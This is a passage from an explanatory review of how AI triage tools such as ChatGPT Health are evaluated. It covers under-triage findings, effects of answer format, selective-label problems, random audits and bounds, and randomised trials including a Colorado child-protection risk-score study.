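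**Minimised symptoms.** When family or friends played down the symptoms, the share of edge-case responses that differed from the tool's usual advice rose from 3.3% to 13.3% (odds ratio 11.7, 95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). Of the 40 shifts, 21 were towards less urgent care, which is close to the half expected by chance, although the abstract reports that most were. Only 3 of 480 edge-case responses fell below the lower acceptable level, and the remarks had no significant effect on under-triage in the cases with one right answer. The remarks therefore affected the tool's advice, but the study doesn't show that they made it miss emergencies.

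ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a suicide helpline banner when a user may be in danger. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 versions of the case without laboratory results and in none of the 16 with normal results. The researchers then tested seven such scenarios, each with and without objective findings, and the banner appeared in only 4 of the 14 cases.

Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) quotes the senior researcher as saying the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk". In one case, where the patient had not thought of a method, the alert banner appeared in 23 of 32 responses, while only one of six cases that mentioned a method triggered it. But according to the reply to reviewers, no systematic relationship with severity emerged. Seven scenarios are enough to show that the banner was unreliable, but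 too few to show that it was less likely to appear when the danger was greater.

Neither race nor gender had a significant effect. The odds ratio for race was 1.96, with an interval from 0.51 to 7.53, so the study can't rule out much more frequent under-triage of Black patients.

### How much rests on four cases

The 52% comes from only four cases, which cover two diagnoses, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. In the published *Peer Review File*, one reviewer objected that the tool wasn't really tested 960 times if most of the variations didn't change its answers. If all 16 variations of a case get the same answer, they provide little more evidence than one.

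The under-triage rate also depends on the choice of emergencies. Reviewers prompted the researchers to add four textbook emergencies: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. If the original set had included these cases, the under-triage rate would have been 33 of 192, or 17%. The researchers ran the extra cases more than two weeks later, so OpenAI may have changed the model in between.

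Another reviewer doubted that cases written by clinicians resemble what consumers type. The researchers replied that real messages would be less complete, so the true error rate was probably no lower. That is plausible for a single message, but a chatbot can ask for the missing information.

An OpenAI spokesperson made a similar point in response, telling Medical Economics that ChatGPT Health was designed for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not for a single recommendation from a single prompt. The company added that few people had access yet and that it was still improving the tool. OpenAI began offering it to users across the United States in July, according to the company's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026).

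### How the answer format changes the error rate

The original prompt required the tool to choose one of four letters, use only the information in the message and ask no questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much these instructions mattered. They couldn't test ChatGPT Health, which wasn't available in Australia, so they gave one version of each of the 60 cases to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

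They used the exact prompt, then rewrote the cases in patients' language and asked for either an ordinary written answer or a single letter. Two other language models converted the written answers to the four-level scale. The table shows how many of 12 responses to each emergency advised going to an emergency department. It gives both counts where the two judging models disagreed.

| Emergency | Exact prompt | Patient's language, written answer | Patient's language, one letter |
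|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis with test results | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 | 3 or 6 | 12 |
| Asthma with measurements | 12 | 7 or 8 | 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Under-triage rate | 17% | 50% | 21% |

Every written answer that counted as a miss still fell in the 24-to-48-hour category. In the ketoacidosis case without test results, the typical answer was that the patient should check her blood sugar and ketones, be seen that day, and go to an emergency department if the readings were high or she couldn't take them. The judging models scored only the main recommendation, not the conditional advice to go to an emergency department. The full answer could be good advice for a patient who has a meter and follows the instructions, but dangerous for one who stops reading after "be seen today".

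The format can also have the opposite effect. On a different asthma case, three models chose the lettered option for emergency care in 0% to 24% of attempts, but recommended emergency care every time when they could answer in their own words. Fraile Navarro and colleagues argued in an earlier version of the paper that natural conversation improves the models' performance, but they have since withdrawn that general claim.

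These results are a good reason not to quote 52% as the rate at which ChatGPT Health misses emergencies, let alone as the rate for AI in general. But they don't show that the tool is reliable, because we can't infer from other models' answers how it would have responded in a conversation. Asthma described by symptoms alone remained a problem in every format, though the models may not have been wrong. A clinician who reviewed the answers without seeing the judging models' scores disagreed that the case clearly required an emergency department.

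### Other chatbots and other emergencies

In *OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side in a Structured Test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave the original 60 cases to a tool made for doctors. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots on 112 psychiatric cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three newer models on questions about breathing problems.

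| Tool | Urgent cases | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | Asthma and ketoacidosis | 52% |
| OpenEvidence | The same cases | 12.5% |
| 15 chatbots | Psychiatric emergencies | 5.5% |
| ChatGPT-5.5 | High-risk breathing problems | 8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | High-risk breathing problems | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 | High-risk breathing problems | 22% |

The rates come from different cases and scales, so they can't be used to rank all these tools, but they show that chatbots don't typically miss half of emergencies.

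The 15 chatbots in the psychiatric test did worst on cases of middling urgency, where ChatGPT Health had done best. In 763 of their 786 errors, they rated the case as too urgent. The chatbots ranked the cases in similar order but set the boundaries between urgency levels in different places. When Weilnhammer and colleagues corrected each chatbot's boundaries and applied them to newly worded messages about the same cases, accuracy improved and the chatbots caught as many emergencies as before. A service using such a chatbot might therefore reduce over-triage by adjusting a boundary, without training a new model, though it would have to check this on new patients.

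A chatbot's stated confidence seems to be of little use in deciding when to hand over a case. In the psychiatric test, 96% of the confidence ratings were "high", including those for all 23 missed emergencies. ChatGPT Health's average stated confidence was 79% when it was right and 76% when it was wrong, and the difference was no longer significant once Ramaswamy and colleagues allowed for differences in case difficulty.

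### A test on 39,375 emergency visits

Hospital records can provide a more realistic mix of cases. Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, used records of 39,375 visits to a university hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece, from June 2024 to July 2025. They gave seven language models an anonymous summary of each patient's age and symptoms, with vital signs where staff had recorded them, and had each model assign a level on the Emergency Severity Index. The reference standard was the level that one of 25 doctors had assigned at the time, after consulting a senior colleague if unsure.

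The main measure was *weighted kappa*, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. A two-level disagreement counts four times as much as a one-level disagreement. The last column shows how much more urgent each model's ratings were than the doctors', on average.

| Model | Same level as the doctor | Weighted kappa | Average lean, in levels |
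|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 59.4% | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 43.6% | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48.0% | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Qwen | 36.7% | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Grok | 34.2% | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 39.5% | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5 Instant | 40.1% | 0.18 | 0.15 |

Agreement was moderate at best. The paper's abstract reports a higher score for Claude Sonnet 4 than its table does, so the ranking near the top is uncertain. All seven models are from 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

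Every model over-triaged on average, but the average can hide dangerous errors. GPT-5 Instant over-triaged the least on average but also agreed with the doctors the least, so many of its errors must have cancelled out. When the researchers asked which patients needed a hospital bed, it identified fewer than 25% of those the doctors chose to admit. Claude Sonnet 4 identified about 75% of them and correctly ruled out about 76% of the rest.

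The study's size makes these measures of agreement precise, but doesn't show who was right when a model and a doctor disagreed. The doctors could see the patients, while the models had only the written record, but doctors also make mistakes. Suppose 100 patients are truly urgent and the doctors recognise 80 of them. A router finds 75 of those 80 and 15 of the 20 the doctors missed. Its true sensitivity is 90%, but measured against the doctors' judgements it is 94%, with 15 apparent false alarms. By that measure, a router that copied the doctors exactly would have 100% sensitivity and no false alarms, but it would miss 20 urgent patients instead of 10.

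### Two reviews from October 2026

Alamoudi and colleagues found only four prospective studies in primary care, none of which examined a machine-learning or generative system. The table compares what counted as under-triage in each study.

| Country | Reference standard | Counted as under-triage | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | Nurse's assessment | Less urgency than the nurse gave | 17.2% of 877 |
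| Netherlands | Telephone nurse's advice | App advised against a call the nurse would have advised | 11% of 126 |
| Canada | Doctor's assessment | Missed urgent case with potential for harm | 2% of 581 |
| United States | Emergency visit within 48 hours | Visit without an emergency recommendation | 12.5% of 16 |

The Finnish researchers also classed 97.6% of the same 877 assessments as safe, because they accepted some advice that was less urgent than the nurse's. The tool can therefore appear to fail one patient in six or one in 42, depending on the measure. Alamoudi and colleagues pooled three of the studies and estimated that 91% of advice was safe, but the confidence interval ran from 32% to 99.5%, which is too wide to be useful. None of the four studies compared errors between social groups, although three recorded patients' age and sex.

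There is more evidence from emergency departments, but it leaves much the same gap. Ashour and colleagues included 27 studies of AI and other digital triage but could pool only four, which gave the AUC of 0.874 mentioned earlier. They expect the AUC in a new setting to fall between about 0.80 and 0.92. Most studies lacked comparable figures at a given threshold, so a hospital can't use the pooled result to work out how many ill patients an AI router would miss at the hospital's current staffing level. The only AI study they describe as real-world evidence from several hospitals compared results before and after the router's introduction, without a control group, so other changes in that period could have affected the results.

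### From written cases to real patients

Chatbot users describe their symptoms differently from test writers. The messages in the psychiatric test were typically about 560 words long and contained every fact needed to judge the urgency. A real user may leave out the most important fact, or exaggerate it to reach a human. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes a study in which a language model gave accurate triage advice by itself but did far worse when real people supplied the information. Some people left out details or misread its answers, and the model sometimes gave too much weight to a single term or responded inconsistently to similar symptoms.

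Good advice also helps only if people follow it. In the American primary-care study, 53% of patients whom the tool sent for emergency care did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. In the Dutch study, 60% of users who received overly urgent advice intended to follow it. If people ignore some warnings and follow some overly urgent advice, the router's error rates alone aren't enough to predict its effect on the service.

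Testers also can't always rely on the clinicians' answer. The three doctors in the ChatGPT Health study agreed closely, but in the psychiatric test two clinicians reading the same case chose the same level only 63% of the time. They disagreed most about cases of intermediate urgency, where the chatbots also scored worst, so some of the chatbots' apparent errors there may be reasonable differences of opinion. For cases like these, a test should either accept more than one answer or use later events as the standard, though using later events has its own problems.

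Even perfect advice might not improve anyone's health. A patient whom the router correctly marks as urgent gains nothing if the practice has no appointments left. None of the four primary-care studies assessed adverse events, so the fact that they reported no harm doesn't show that the systems are safe.

A practice can still use written cases to reject a bad router before any patient depends on it. It could remove identifying details from its old messages, have several clinicians sort them independently, and record where they disagree. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend writing patients' replies in advance, so that a tool can ask questions before it gives its answer. The practice should also set a separate limit for each kind of error before it sees the results. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* reports a test with limits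 set this way, in which the tool met the limit for over-triage but failed the limits for under-triage.

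## Measuring errors when the outcomes of people not escalated are missing

A written case comes with an answer that clinicians have already agreed on. With real patients, the routing decision affects whether anyone learns the answer, and it can change what happens to the patient. A method that solves one of these problems may not address the other.

### Missing outcomes and changed outcomes

Data have *selective labels* when they include outcomes only for the cases that earlier decisions selected. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of bail. If the judge detains a defendant, the court doesn't learn whether he would have failed to return. At a GP practice, the doctor finds out whether an escalated patient was urgent, but usually nobody checks the others. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists similar cases in laboratory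 testing, hiring, lending and wildlife conservation.

A router trained on such data can learn the wrong risks. Suppose 1,000 patients write to the practice about a cough. A nurse phones them all and escalates the 100 who sound breathless, but doesn't record the breathlessness. Thirty of those 100 prove urgent. Another 9 of the remaining 900 are also urgent, but the practice never hears about them. A router trained on the doctors' records would estimate that a patient with a cough has a 30% risk of being urgent, when the true figure is 3.9%. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, describe this as estimating P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1) instead of P(Y = 1 | X), where Y = 1 means the case is urgent, X is the recorded information and D = 1 means a human selected the case.

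The other problem is that help changes outcomes, as seen earlier with past records, so a correct alarm can look false. Suppose a router escalates 100 patients who each have a 40% chance of being hospitalized without prompt care and a 10% chance with it, and ten are hospitalized. A manager who judges the router by hospital admissions would count 90 false alarms, but 30 of those 90 patients stayed out of hospital because they got prompt care. Even complete records on all 100 patients wouldn't show this.

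Both problems can affect the same score. American child-protection agencies receive more than 4.1 million calls a year, according to *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019), and some use scores that predict whether a child will be reported again or be placed in foster care. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) notes that agencies observe outcomes such as foster placement only for the calls they investigate. An investigation may also bring the family help that prevents another report, which would make a high score look mistaken.

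Missed cases are easier to count in a hospital, where staff see patients whether or not the system flags them. Liu and colleagues cite an outside evaluation of a widely used model that warns staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In that evaluation, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospital patients.

### A random audit of the people left waiting

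Suppose an online service handles 10,000 people. Its router escalates 1,000 of them, and clinicians find that 200 of those are urgent. One in five escalations was correct, but the service can't estimate the router's sensitivity because it hasn't checked any of the other 9,000 people.

It then picks 300 of the 9,000 at random and has clinicians assess them. Six of the 300 (2%) are urgent. If the rate is the same across all 9,000, the router missed about 180 urgent people, and its sensitivity is 200 / (200 + 180), or about 53%. A router could easily score much higher on written cases.

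The rate is based on only six cases, so chance could affect it a lot. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 4.3%, which means between 66 and 387 missed cases and a sensitivity between 34% and 75%. The table shows how the range would change if the service checked fewer or more people and found the same 2%.

| People checked | Urgent people found | Range for missed cases | Range for sensitivity |
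|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 22 to 634 | 24% to 90% |
| 300 | 6 | 66 to 387 | 34% to 75% |
| 1,200 | 24 | 116 to 266 | 43% to 63% |

Checking four times as many people roughly halves the width of the range. A GP practice that checks three people a day, as suggested earlier, would need about five months to check 300. Finding no urgent cases among the 300 wouldn't prove the router safe, since it could still plausibly have missed 90 among the 9,000.

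**Checking more people near the threshold.** The service can get a more precise estimate from 300 checks by checking a larger share of the people who scored just below the threshold. Suppose 1,000 of the 9,000 are in this group. The service checks 100 of them and finds 14 urgent cases, then checks 200 of the other 8,000 and finds one. Each person checked near the threshold represents 10 people, and each of the others checked represents 40, so the estimate is 14 × 10 + 1 × 40, or 180 missed cases again. The range for sensitivity is now roughly 35% to 65%.

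Without the reweighting, 15 urgent people in 300 would look like a rate of 5%, which would imply 450 missed cases and a sensitivity of only 31%.

Most of the improvement is at the top of the range. The bottom hardly changes, because finding one urgent person in a sample of 200 low scorers is compatible with more than 200 missed cases among all 8,000. Skipping checks on low scorers to save effort would be a mistake, since they may include patients who play down serious symptoms.

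The audit also depends on how well the clinicians recognise urgent cases. If they recognise only 80% of them in both groups, the estimated sensitivity stays the same, because both counts shrink in proportion. But if they recognise every urgent case among the escalated patients and only 80% among the audited ones, the true number of missed cases is 225 and the true sensitivity is 47%. That could happen if clinicians are less careful with patients they know the router did not escalate. The service can prevent this by mixing the audited patients into the ordinary queue without marking them.

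This kind of audit largely avoids the problem of changed outcomes, because clinicians judge urgency at the first contact, before any treatment has had time to work. For the same reason, it can't show whether the contact helped the patient.

**Continuing audits after release.** An audit done before launch covers only the patients and the router of that month. Later, a flu season may arrive, the supplier may update the model, or patients may learn which answers get them a call. If monthly audits usually find about six urgent people and one finds 15, managers should investigate, because a count at least that high would occur by chance in only roughly 1 in 700 audits if nothing had changed. The audited cases are also the only ones below the threshold that the next version of the router can learn from, and training on them helps prevent the feedback trap described earlier. Each of the 300 randomly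 chosen people would count 30 times in training, to represent the 9,000 they were drawn from.

### Worst-case bounds

A service that hasn't done an audit can still calculate the highest and lowest possible values of its router's sensitivity. Sensitivity would be 100% if none of the 9,000 people not escalated were urgent, and 2% if all of them were. This range requires no assumptions, but it is so wide that it is almost useless.

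We can narrow the range with the mild assumption that people who scored below the threshold are, on average, no more likely to be urgent than those who scored just above it. If 4% of those just above it proved urgent, the router missed at most 360 people, and its sensitivity is at least 36%. The assumption fails if the router gets the ranking badly wrong, for example by giving low scores to a large group of patients who describe their symptoms in unusual words.

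Bounds are also useful when an audit is incomplete. Suppose 60 of the 300 people never answer the phone, and all six urgent cases are among the 240 who do. If none of the 60 is urgent, the estimate stays at 180 missed cases. If all 60 are urgent, the estimate rises to 1,980 and sensitivity is 9%. The true number is probably much closer to 180, but some of the 60 may not be answering because they are in hospital. A service should therefore put more effort into finding those 60 people than into phoning 60 new ones.

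Estimating a single figure without an audit requires stronger assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only bounds for the case where the human decision-maker knows things that the algorithm doesn't. To get a single figure, it assumes that outcomes are *missing at random*, meaning that among people with the same recorded information, those selected and those not selected are equally likely to have the outcome. It also assumes *overlap*, meaning that people of every kind have some chance of being selected.

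The nurse who listens for breathlessness breaks the missing-at-random assumption, and a router that escalates everybody above 60 and nobody below it breaks overlap. A random audit of the slow list satisfies both assumptions, because it picks people by chance and anybody on the list can be picked.

### Comparing lenient and strict staff

Some services can learn from existing differences in how readily their staff escalate. A method that Lakkaraju and colleagues call *contraction* uses these differences to compare a model with human decision-makers.

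Suppose two nurses each receive 5,000 messages at random. The generous nurse escalates 2,000 of hers, and 400 prove urgent. The strict nurse escalates 1,000, and 275 prove urgent. Since the messages were similar, the strict nurse must have missed about 125 people whom the generous nurse would have caught, so her sensitivity is at most about 69%.

To test a router at the strict nurse's workload, the service has it score the 2,000 messages that the generous nurse escalated and keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores. Doctors have already seen all these patients, so their outcomes are known. If 350 of the 1,000 were urgent, this method finds 75 more urgent people than the strict nurse did, with the same number of appointments.

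Lakkaraju and colleagues designed the method to work even when staff act on information missing from the data. Kleinberg and colleagues also used differences between judges in their 2018 study of bail, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. The comparison depends on cases reaching staff more or less at random. It fails if the generous nurse works nights, when sicker people write in. It also fails if she is generous in what she counts as urgent as well as in whom she escalates.

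Even when the assumption holds, the result measures the router and the generous nurse together. She had already set aside 3,000 messages, perhaps with skill that the router lacks, so the router might do worse alone. Nobody checked those 3,000 people either, and a kind of illness that both nurses overlook would go undetected.

### Comparing people on either side of the threshold

A fixed threshold makes it possible to estimate the effect of escalation. If the threshold is 60, someone who scores 61 is very similar to someone who scores 59, but only the first is escalated. Suppose 9% of the 2,000 people just below the threshold end up in hospital within a month, compared with 6% of the 2,000 just above it. Escalation then seems to prevent about 3 admissions per 100 people, give or take 1.6. With only 400 people on each side, the margin of error would be 3.6 points, too wide to show that escalation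 helped.

This method, known as *regression discontinuity*, assumes that the two groups would have fared about equally if neither had been escalated. Patients can break that assumption by gaming the score. If they know which answers lift them just over the line, the group above it will include people who exaggerated and were never very ill, and escalation will appear to work better than it does. The method also can't separate the effect of the appointment from the effect of anything else triggered by the same cut-off, such as a text message listing danger signs that goes to everyone above 60.

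The answer also applies only near the threshold. People who score 95 may gain far more from escalation, or may be beyond help. The comparison doesn't count missed cases either, because a 9% admission rate just below the threshold includes both people who needed urgent care when they wrote and people who fell ill two weeks later.

### Following people into later records

A service can instead link everyone to hospital and death records. This covers all 10,000 people cheaply and finds some harms that a phone call would miss. It assumes that urgent cases eventually appear in the records, and that the records reflect how ill each person was when the router made its decision.

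Neither is entirely true. Suppose 60 of the 9,000 people left waiting go into hospital within a week of writing, with the problem they wrote about. The audit estimated about 180 missed cases, so a third of them would appear in the records. The rest may have recovered after a miserable week at home, gone to a hospital outside the linked system, or found another doctor.

Estimates of sensitivity become even less accurate when escalation changes patients' outcomes. Suppose 40 of the 200 urgent patients whom the router escalated also go into hospital. Judged by admissions, the router caught 40 of 100 cases, a sensitivity of 40%. If better same-day care then kept another 20 of these patients out of hospital, the measured sensitivity would fall to 20 of 80, or 25%, even though the router's decisions had not changed.

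Later records are therefore much better for finding individual failures than for calculating error rates. The 60 admissions are a minimum count of the service's serious misses, and somebody should read all 60 messages.

### Predicting recovery after cardiac arrest

Sometimes no audit can recover the missing outcome. Many people resuscitated after cardiac arrest remain in a coma on life support. If the doctors see no chance of recovery, most families choose to withdraw treatment, and the patient dies. Researchers can't use that death to check a model that predicts recovery with continued treatment, because the treatment stopped. If they count the death as a failure to recover, as many have, the model partly learns to predict when doctors will give up on a patient.

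In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 such patients from one American hospital. The outcome was known for 1,068, of whom 726 recovered consciousness and left hospital alive. It was unknown for the other 1,429, of whom 867 died after doctors withdrew treatment and 562 had organ failure or another cardiac arrest that cut the attempt at recovery short.

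#### What the experts were asked

For the patients with unknown outcomes, Shen and colleagues used judgements from an earlier project. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) had recruited 38 specialists from several countries for *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*. Groups of three or four heard each case presented by video, with the original brain scans, and could ask questions. Each expert then separately estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued, on a seven-step scale from no chance to more than 50%. The work took 1,032 hours of expert time, or about 43 minutes per patient.

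The experts all put the chance below 1% in 36% of cases and at 1% or more in 16%. In the remaining 48%, they disagreed about whether it was below 1%, a threshold clinicians often use when deciding whether to continue treatment. Worst-case bounds on the share of all patients with a good outcome were too wide to be useful, ranging from 26% to 86%.

Elmer and colleagues checked the experts in two ways. They presented 34 cases again at least a year later, and the experts typically gave the same rating as before. They also included 30 patients who had recovered, without revealing the outcome, and no expert put the chance of recovery below 25%. This suggests that the experts were not unduly pessimistic in clear cases, but a test made up only of recoveries can't detect undue optimism. The experts also knew that the patients with unknown outcomes had died, and they had trained in hospitals where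 withdrawing treatment hides mistakes.

#### How the models changed

Shen and colleagues trained models that each gave a different weight to the experts' estimates. For patients with known outcomes, they tested the models using the AUC and the *Brier score*, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. A perfect score is zero, and giving everybody a 50% chance scores 0.25. For patients with missing outcomes, they measured the average gap between the model's probability and the experts'.

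| Model | AUC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Gap from experts, unknown outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Moderate weight on experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Heavy weight on experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

The last two models also gave extra weight to patients with known poor outcomes. The three models were indistinguishable by AUC. The model trained only on known outcomes had clearly the best Brier score but clearly the worst agreement with the experts.

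The model trained on patients with known outcomes very likely overrated those with unknown outcomes, because 68% of the people it learned from had recovered and doctors had kept treating them partly because they looked promising. But the model closest to the experts isn't the one to use either. It came close to their estimates partly by giving almost everybody a low chance of recovery, and on known outcomes it did worse than a model that always answered 50%. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that agreeing with the experts doesn't make a model right. Their results show how much the choice of model matters, but not which model is closest to the truth.

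In an earlier study of the same problem, *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025) found that what happens to an individual patient could depend on that choice. They built ten models that differed only in how they handled patients whose treatment had stopped. For four of the models, the table shows the share of those patients whose predicted chance of recovery fell below 1%.

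| Treatment of the unknown outcomes | AUC, known outcomes | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.925 | 30.1% |
| Counted as no recovery | 0.925 | 52.0% |
| Copied from the most similar patient with a known outcome | 0.924 | 23.4% |
| Set to the most optimistic expert's estimate | 0.926 | 0.6% |

The ten models also ranked patients differently. One model put 74 patients in the bottom third whom another put in the top third, so recalibrating the scores wouldn't have removed the disagreement. Reweighting couldn't resolve it either, because it requires overlap, and some patients had practically no chance of staying on life support. Conversations with families also influenced decisions but didn't appear in the data.

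A GP practice is in a much better position, because it can phone the people on its slow list and find out what happened to them. It should ask experts to guess only about what a phone call can't reveal, such as whether an escalated patient would have come to harm without the appointment. It could still borrow the idea of building several versions of a router with different assumptions about the people nobody checked. Schoeffer and colleagues suggest that disagreement between such versions could show when to seek a second opinion. Patients whose scores differ a lot between versions would also be worth auditing.

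### Choosing a method

| Method | Question it answers | Problem it deals with |
|---|---|---|
| Random audit | How many urgent people does the router miss? | Missing outcomes |
| Worst-case bounds | How high could the miss rate be? | Missing outcomes |
| Lenient and strict staff | Would the router choose better than strict staff, given the same number of slots? | Missing outcomes |
| Either side of the threshold | Does escalation help people who only just qualify? | Changed outcomes |
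| Later records | How many people came to recorded harm after the router left them waiting? | Missing outcomes, in part |
| Expert judgement | What might have happened to people whose outcome nobody can observe? | Both, but only as well as the experts can guess |

Most services should start with the random audit. It needs the fewest assumptions, and the other methods are easier to interpret once the service knows roughly how many people it is missing. A service will usually need a randomised trial to learn how much escalation helps people across the whole range of scores.

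### The ethics of varying who gets attention

An audit assigns some of a clinician's time at random. If that time is extra, nobody is worse off, and the urgent people the audit finds are much better off. If it comes out of the ordinary slots, other patients lose it. In the example, 14% of the people just below the threshold were urgent, so using all 300 checks on them would have found about 42 urgent people, compared with 6 for a purely random audit and 15 for the uneven one.

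That is a real drawback, but the service couldn't have known about the 14% without checking. A small continuing audit seems easy to defend on these numbers, especially one that samples more heavily near the threshold. Clinicians must also act on what they find. It would be indefensible to leave an urgent patient on the slow list to see what happens, even though the data would be cleaner.

Withholding escalation from people above the threshold is harder to justify. No practice should leave patients with crushing chest pain in the slow queue to measure how much the fast queue helps. The case for withholding is stronger in the kind of outreach programme discussed earlier, which has more candidates than places and may not help anyone.

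An audit can do harm when the attention people receive is a burden. A child-protection agency that investigated randomly chosen families would put innocent parents through a frightening experience to measure its errors. Instead, experienced staff could review a random sample of the calls the agency screened out, without knowing the original decision, and open an investigation only if they found good reason. This would catch misjudged calls but not dangers the caller never mentioned. A chatbot company looking for missed threats has a similar problem, because staff would have to read private conversations that had raised no suspicion. Removing names first would reduce the intrusion but not eliminate it.

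Chance already affects who gets help, though some people will object to any use of it. A patient's place in the queue depends on whether the generous nurse or the strict one is on shift, and usually nobody tells the patient or learns from the difference. A practice could say on its form that it phones a few people at random to check its own decisions. Most patients would probably accept that, and some might be glad of it.

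## Trials that show whether routing helps people

A random audit measures how many people with urgent needs a router misses. To learn whether finding them helps, a service has to run two arrangements at the same time and randomly assign people to one or the other.

### What a service can randomise

When staff see the router's score but make the final decision, a trial's result depends partly on how often they act on the score. Suppose a practice's nurses find 80 of 100 urgent patients unaided, and the router alone would find 90. If the nurses see the score but rarely change their minds, they might find 83, and the trial would measure a gain of 3 patients. That is the right figure for a practice that plans to use the score as advice, but it is a poor guide to how well the router ranks patients.

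A trial could compare two rules for a service: sending everyone who scores above a threshold straight to a doctor, or seeing people in order of arrival. Any difference in outcomes would reflect everything that changes with the rule, so the trial would show whether the changes together help people, but not which of them do.

Researchers in the Camden trial randomly chose which of 800 patients joined the programme. This tested whether the programme helped, but not whether a router could pick the patients it would help most. A service can test both by randomly choosing whom to help among the people its router ranks high, and doing the same among those it ranks lower. Suppose a phone call cuts hospital admissions from 20% to 14% in the high-ranked group and from 6% to 5% in the lower-ranked group. Then 100 calls prevent six admissions if the service follows the router and calls high-ranked people,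 but only one if it calls lower-ranked people. If 100 calls prevented three admissions in either group, the calls would work, but following the router's ranking would prevent no extra admissions.

### Patients who share a queue

Most trials assume that what happens to one participant doesn't affect another. A shared queue breaks this assumption, a problem that statisticians call *interference*.

Suppose 20 patients are waiting, four of them urgent, and one doctor spends six minutes with each. If she sees them in random order, the urgent patients wait 57 minutes on average. If a router identifies all four and puts them first, their average wait falls to 9 minutes.

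Now suppose a trial picks ten of the 20 patients at random for the router to score, and two of the ten are urgent. Those two go first and wait 3 minutes on average. The other two urgent patients are somewhere among the remaining 18 and wait 63 minutes on average. The measured saving is 60 minutes, which is too high because moving the first two patients to the front made the others wait longer.

A useless router could produce the same result. If it gives an urgent label to every patient it scores, the ten scored patients wait 27 minutes on average and the other ten wait 87. The difference is again 60 minutes, but scoring all 20 patients this way would save no time.

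Randomising whole practices avoids the problem, because patients at different practices don't compete for the same doctor. The result is less precise, though, because 40 practices provide much less information than thousands of unrelated patients. A service with only one site can instead switch the router on and off for randomly chosen weeks. This works best if the queue clears between periods, because a backlog from a week without the router would make the next week look worse.

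### A risk score for hotline teams in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a child protection trial of the first design. In a large Colorado county, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to discuss reports of possible abuse or neglect. They send an investigator to about 30% of the families. From November 2020 to March 2022, a random draw determined whether a team could see a risk score for the children in a household. The trial covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports.

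The score runs from 1 to 20 and reflects the chance that the agency will place the child in foster care within two years. That chance is below 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15 and 48% at 20. The model relies mainly on the family's past dealings with the agency and doesn't use the new allegation, which the team hears before looking at the score. Staff could already look up nearly all the information the model uses, and they were free to ignore the score. They wrote the score down in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

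A household kept its assignment if someone reported it again. Fitzpatrick and colleagues tested a similar tool in another agency, but randomised by team and day instead. If staff can see scores on half of the team-days, a family reported three times has a 7 in 8 chance of having its score seen at least once, so the two groups become more alike over time.

#### What happened to the children

Teams with the score investigated the same share of families as teams without it. Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records to count six kinds of visit that can indicate abuse or neglect. The last column of the table gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the score had no effect.

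| Type of hospital visit | Visits per child without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, urgent or trauma | 0.543 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 0.137 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Drugs or alcohol | 0.079 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Diagnosed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.59 |

The fall in injury admissions is smaller than the 29% Grimon and Mills reported in the August 2025 version of the paper. The current estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%.

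None of the six results is conclusive alone, but all point toward less harm with the score. Grimon and Mills combined them into one index of harm, which was 0.05 standard deviations lower with the score (p = 0.046). The share of children in the worst 1% of the index fell from 1.5% to about 0.6%, or roughly 20 children, though the researchers had not planned that comparison.

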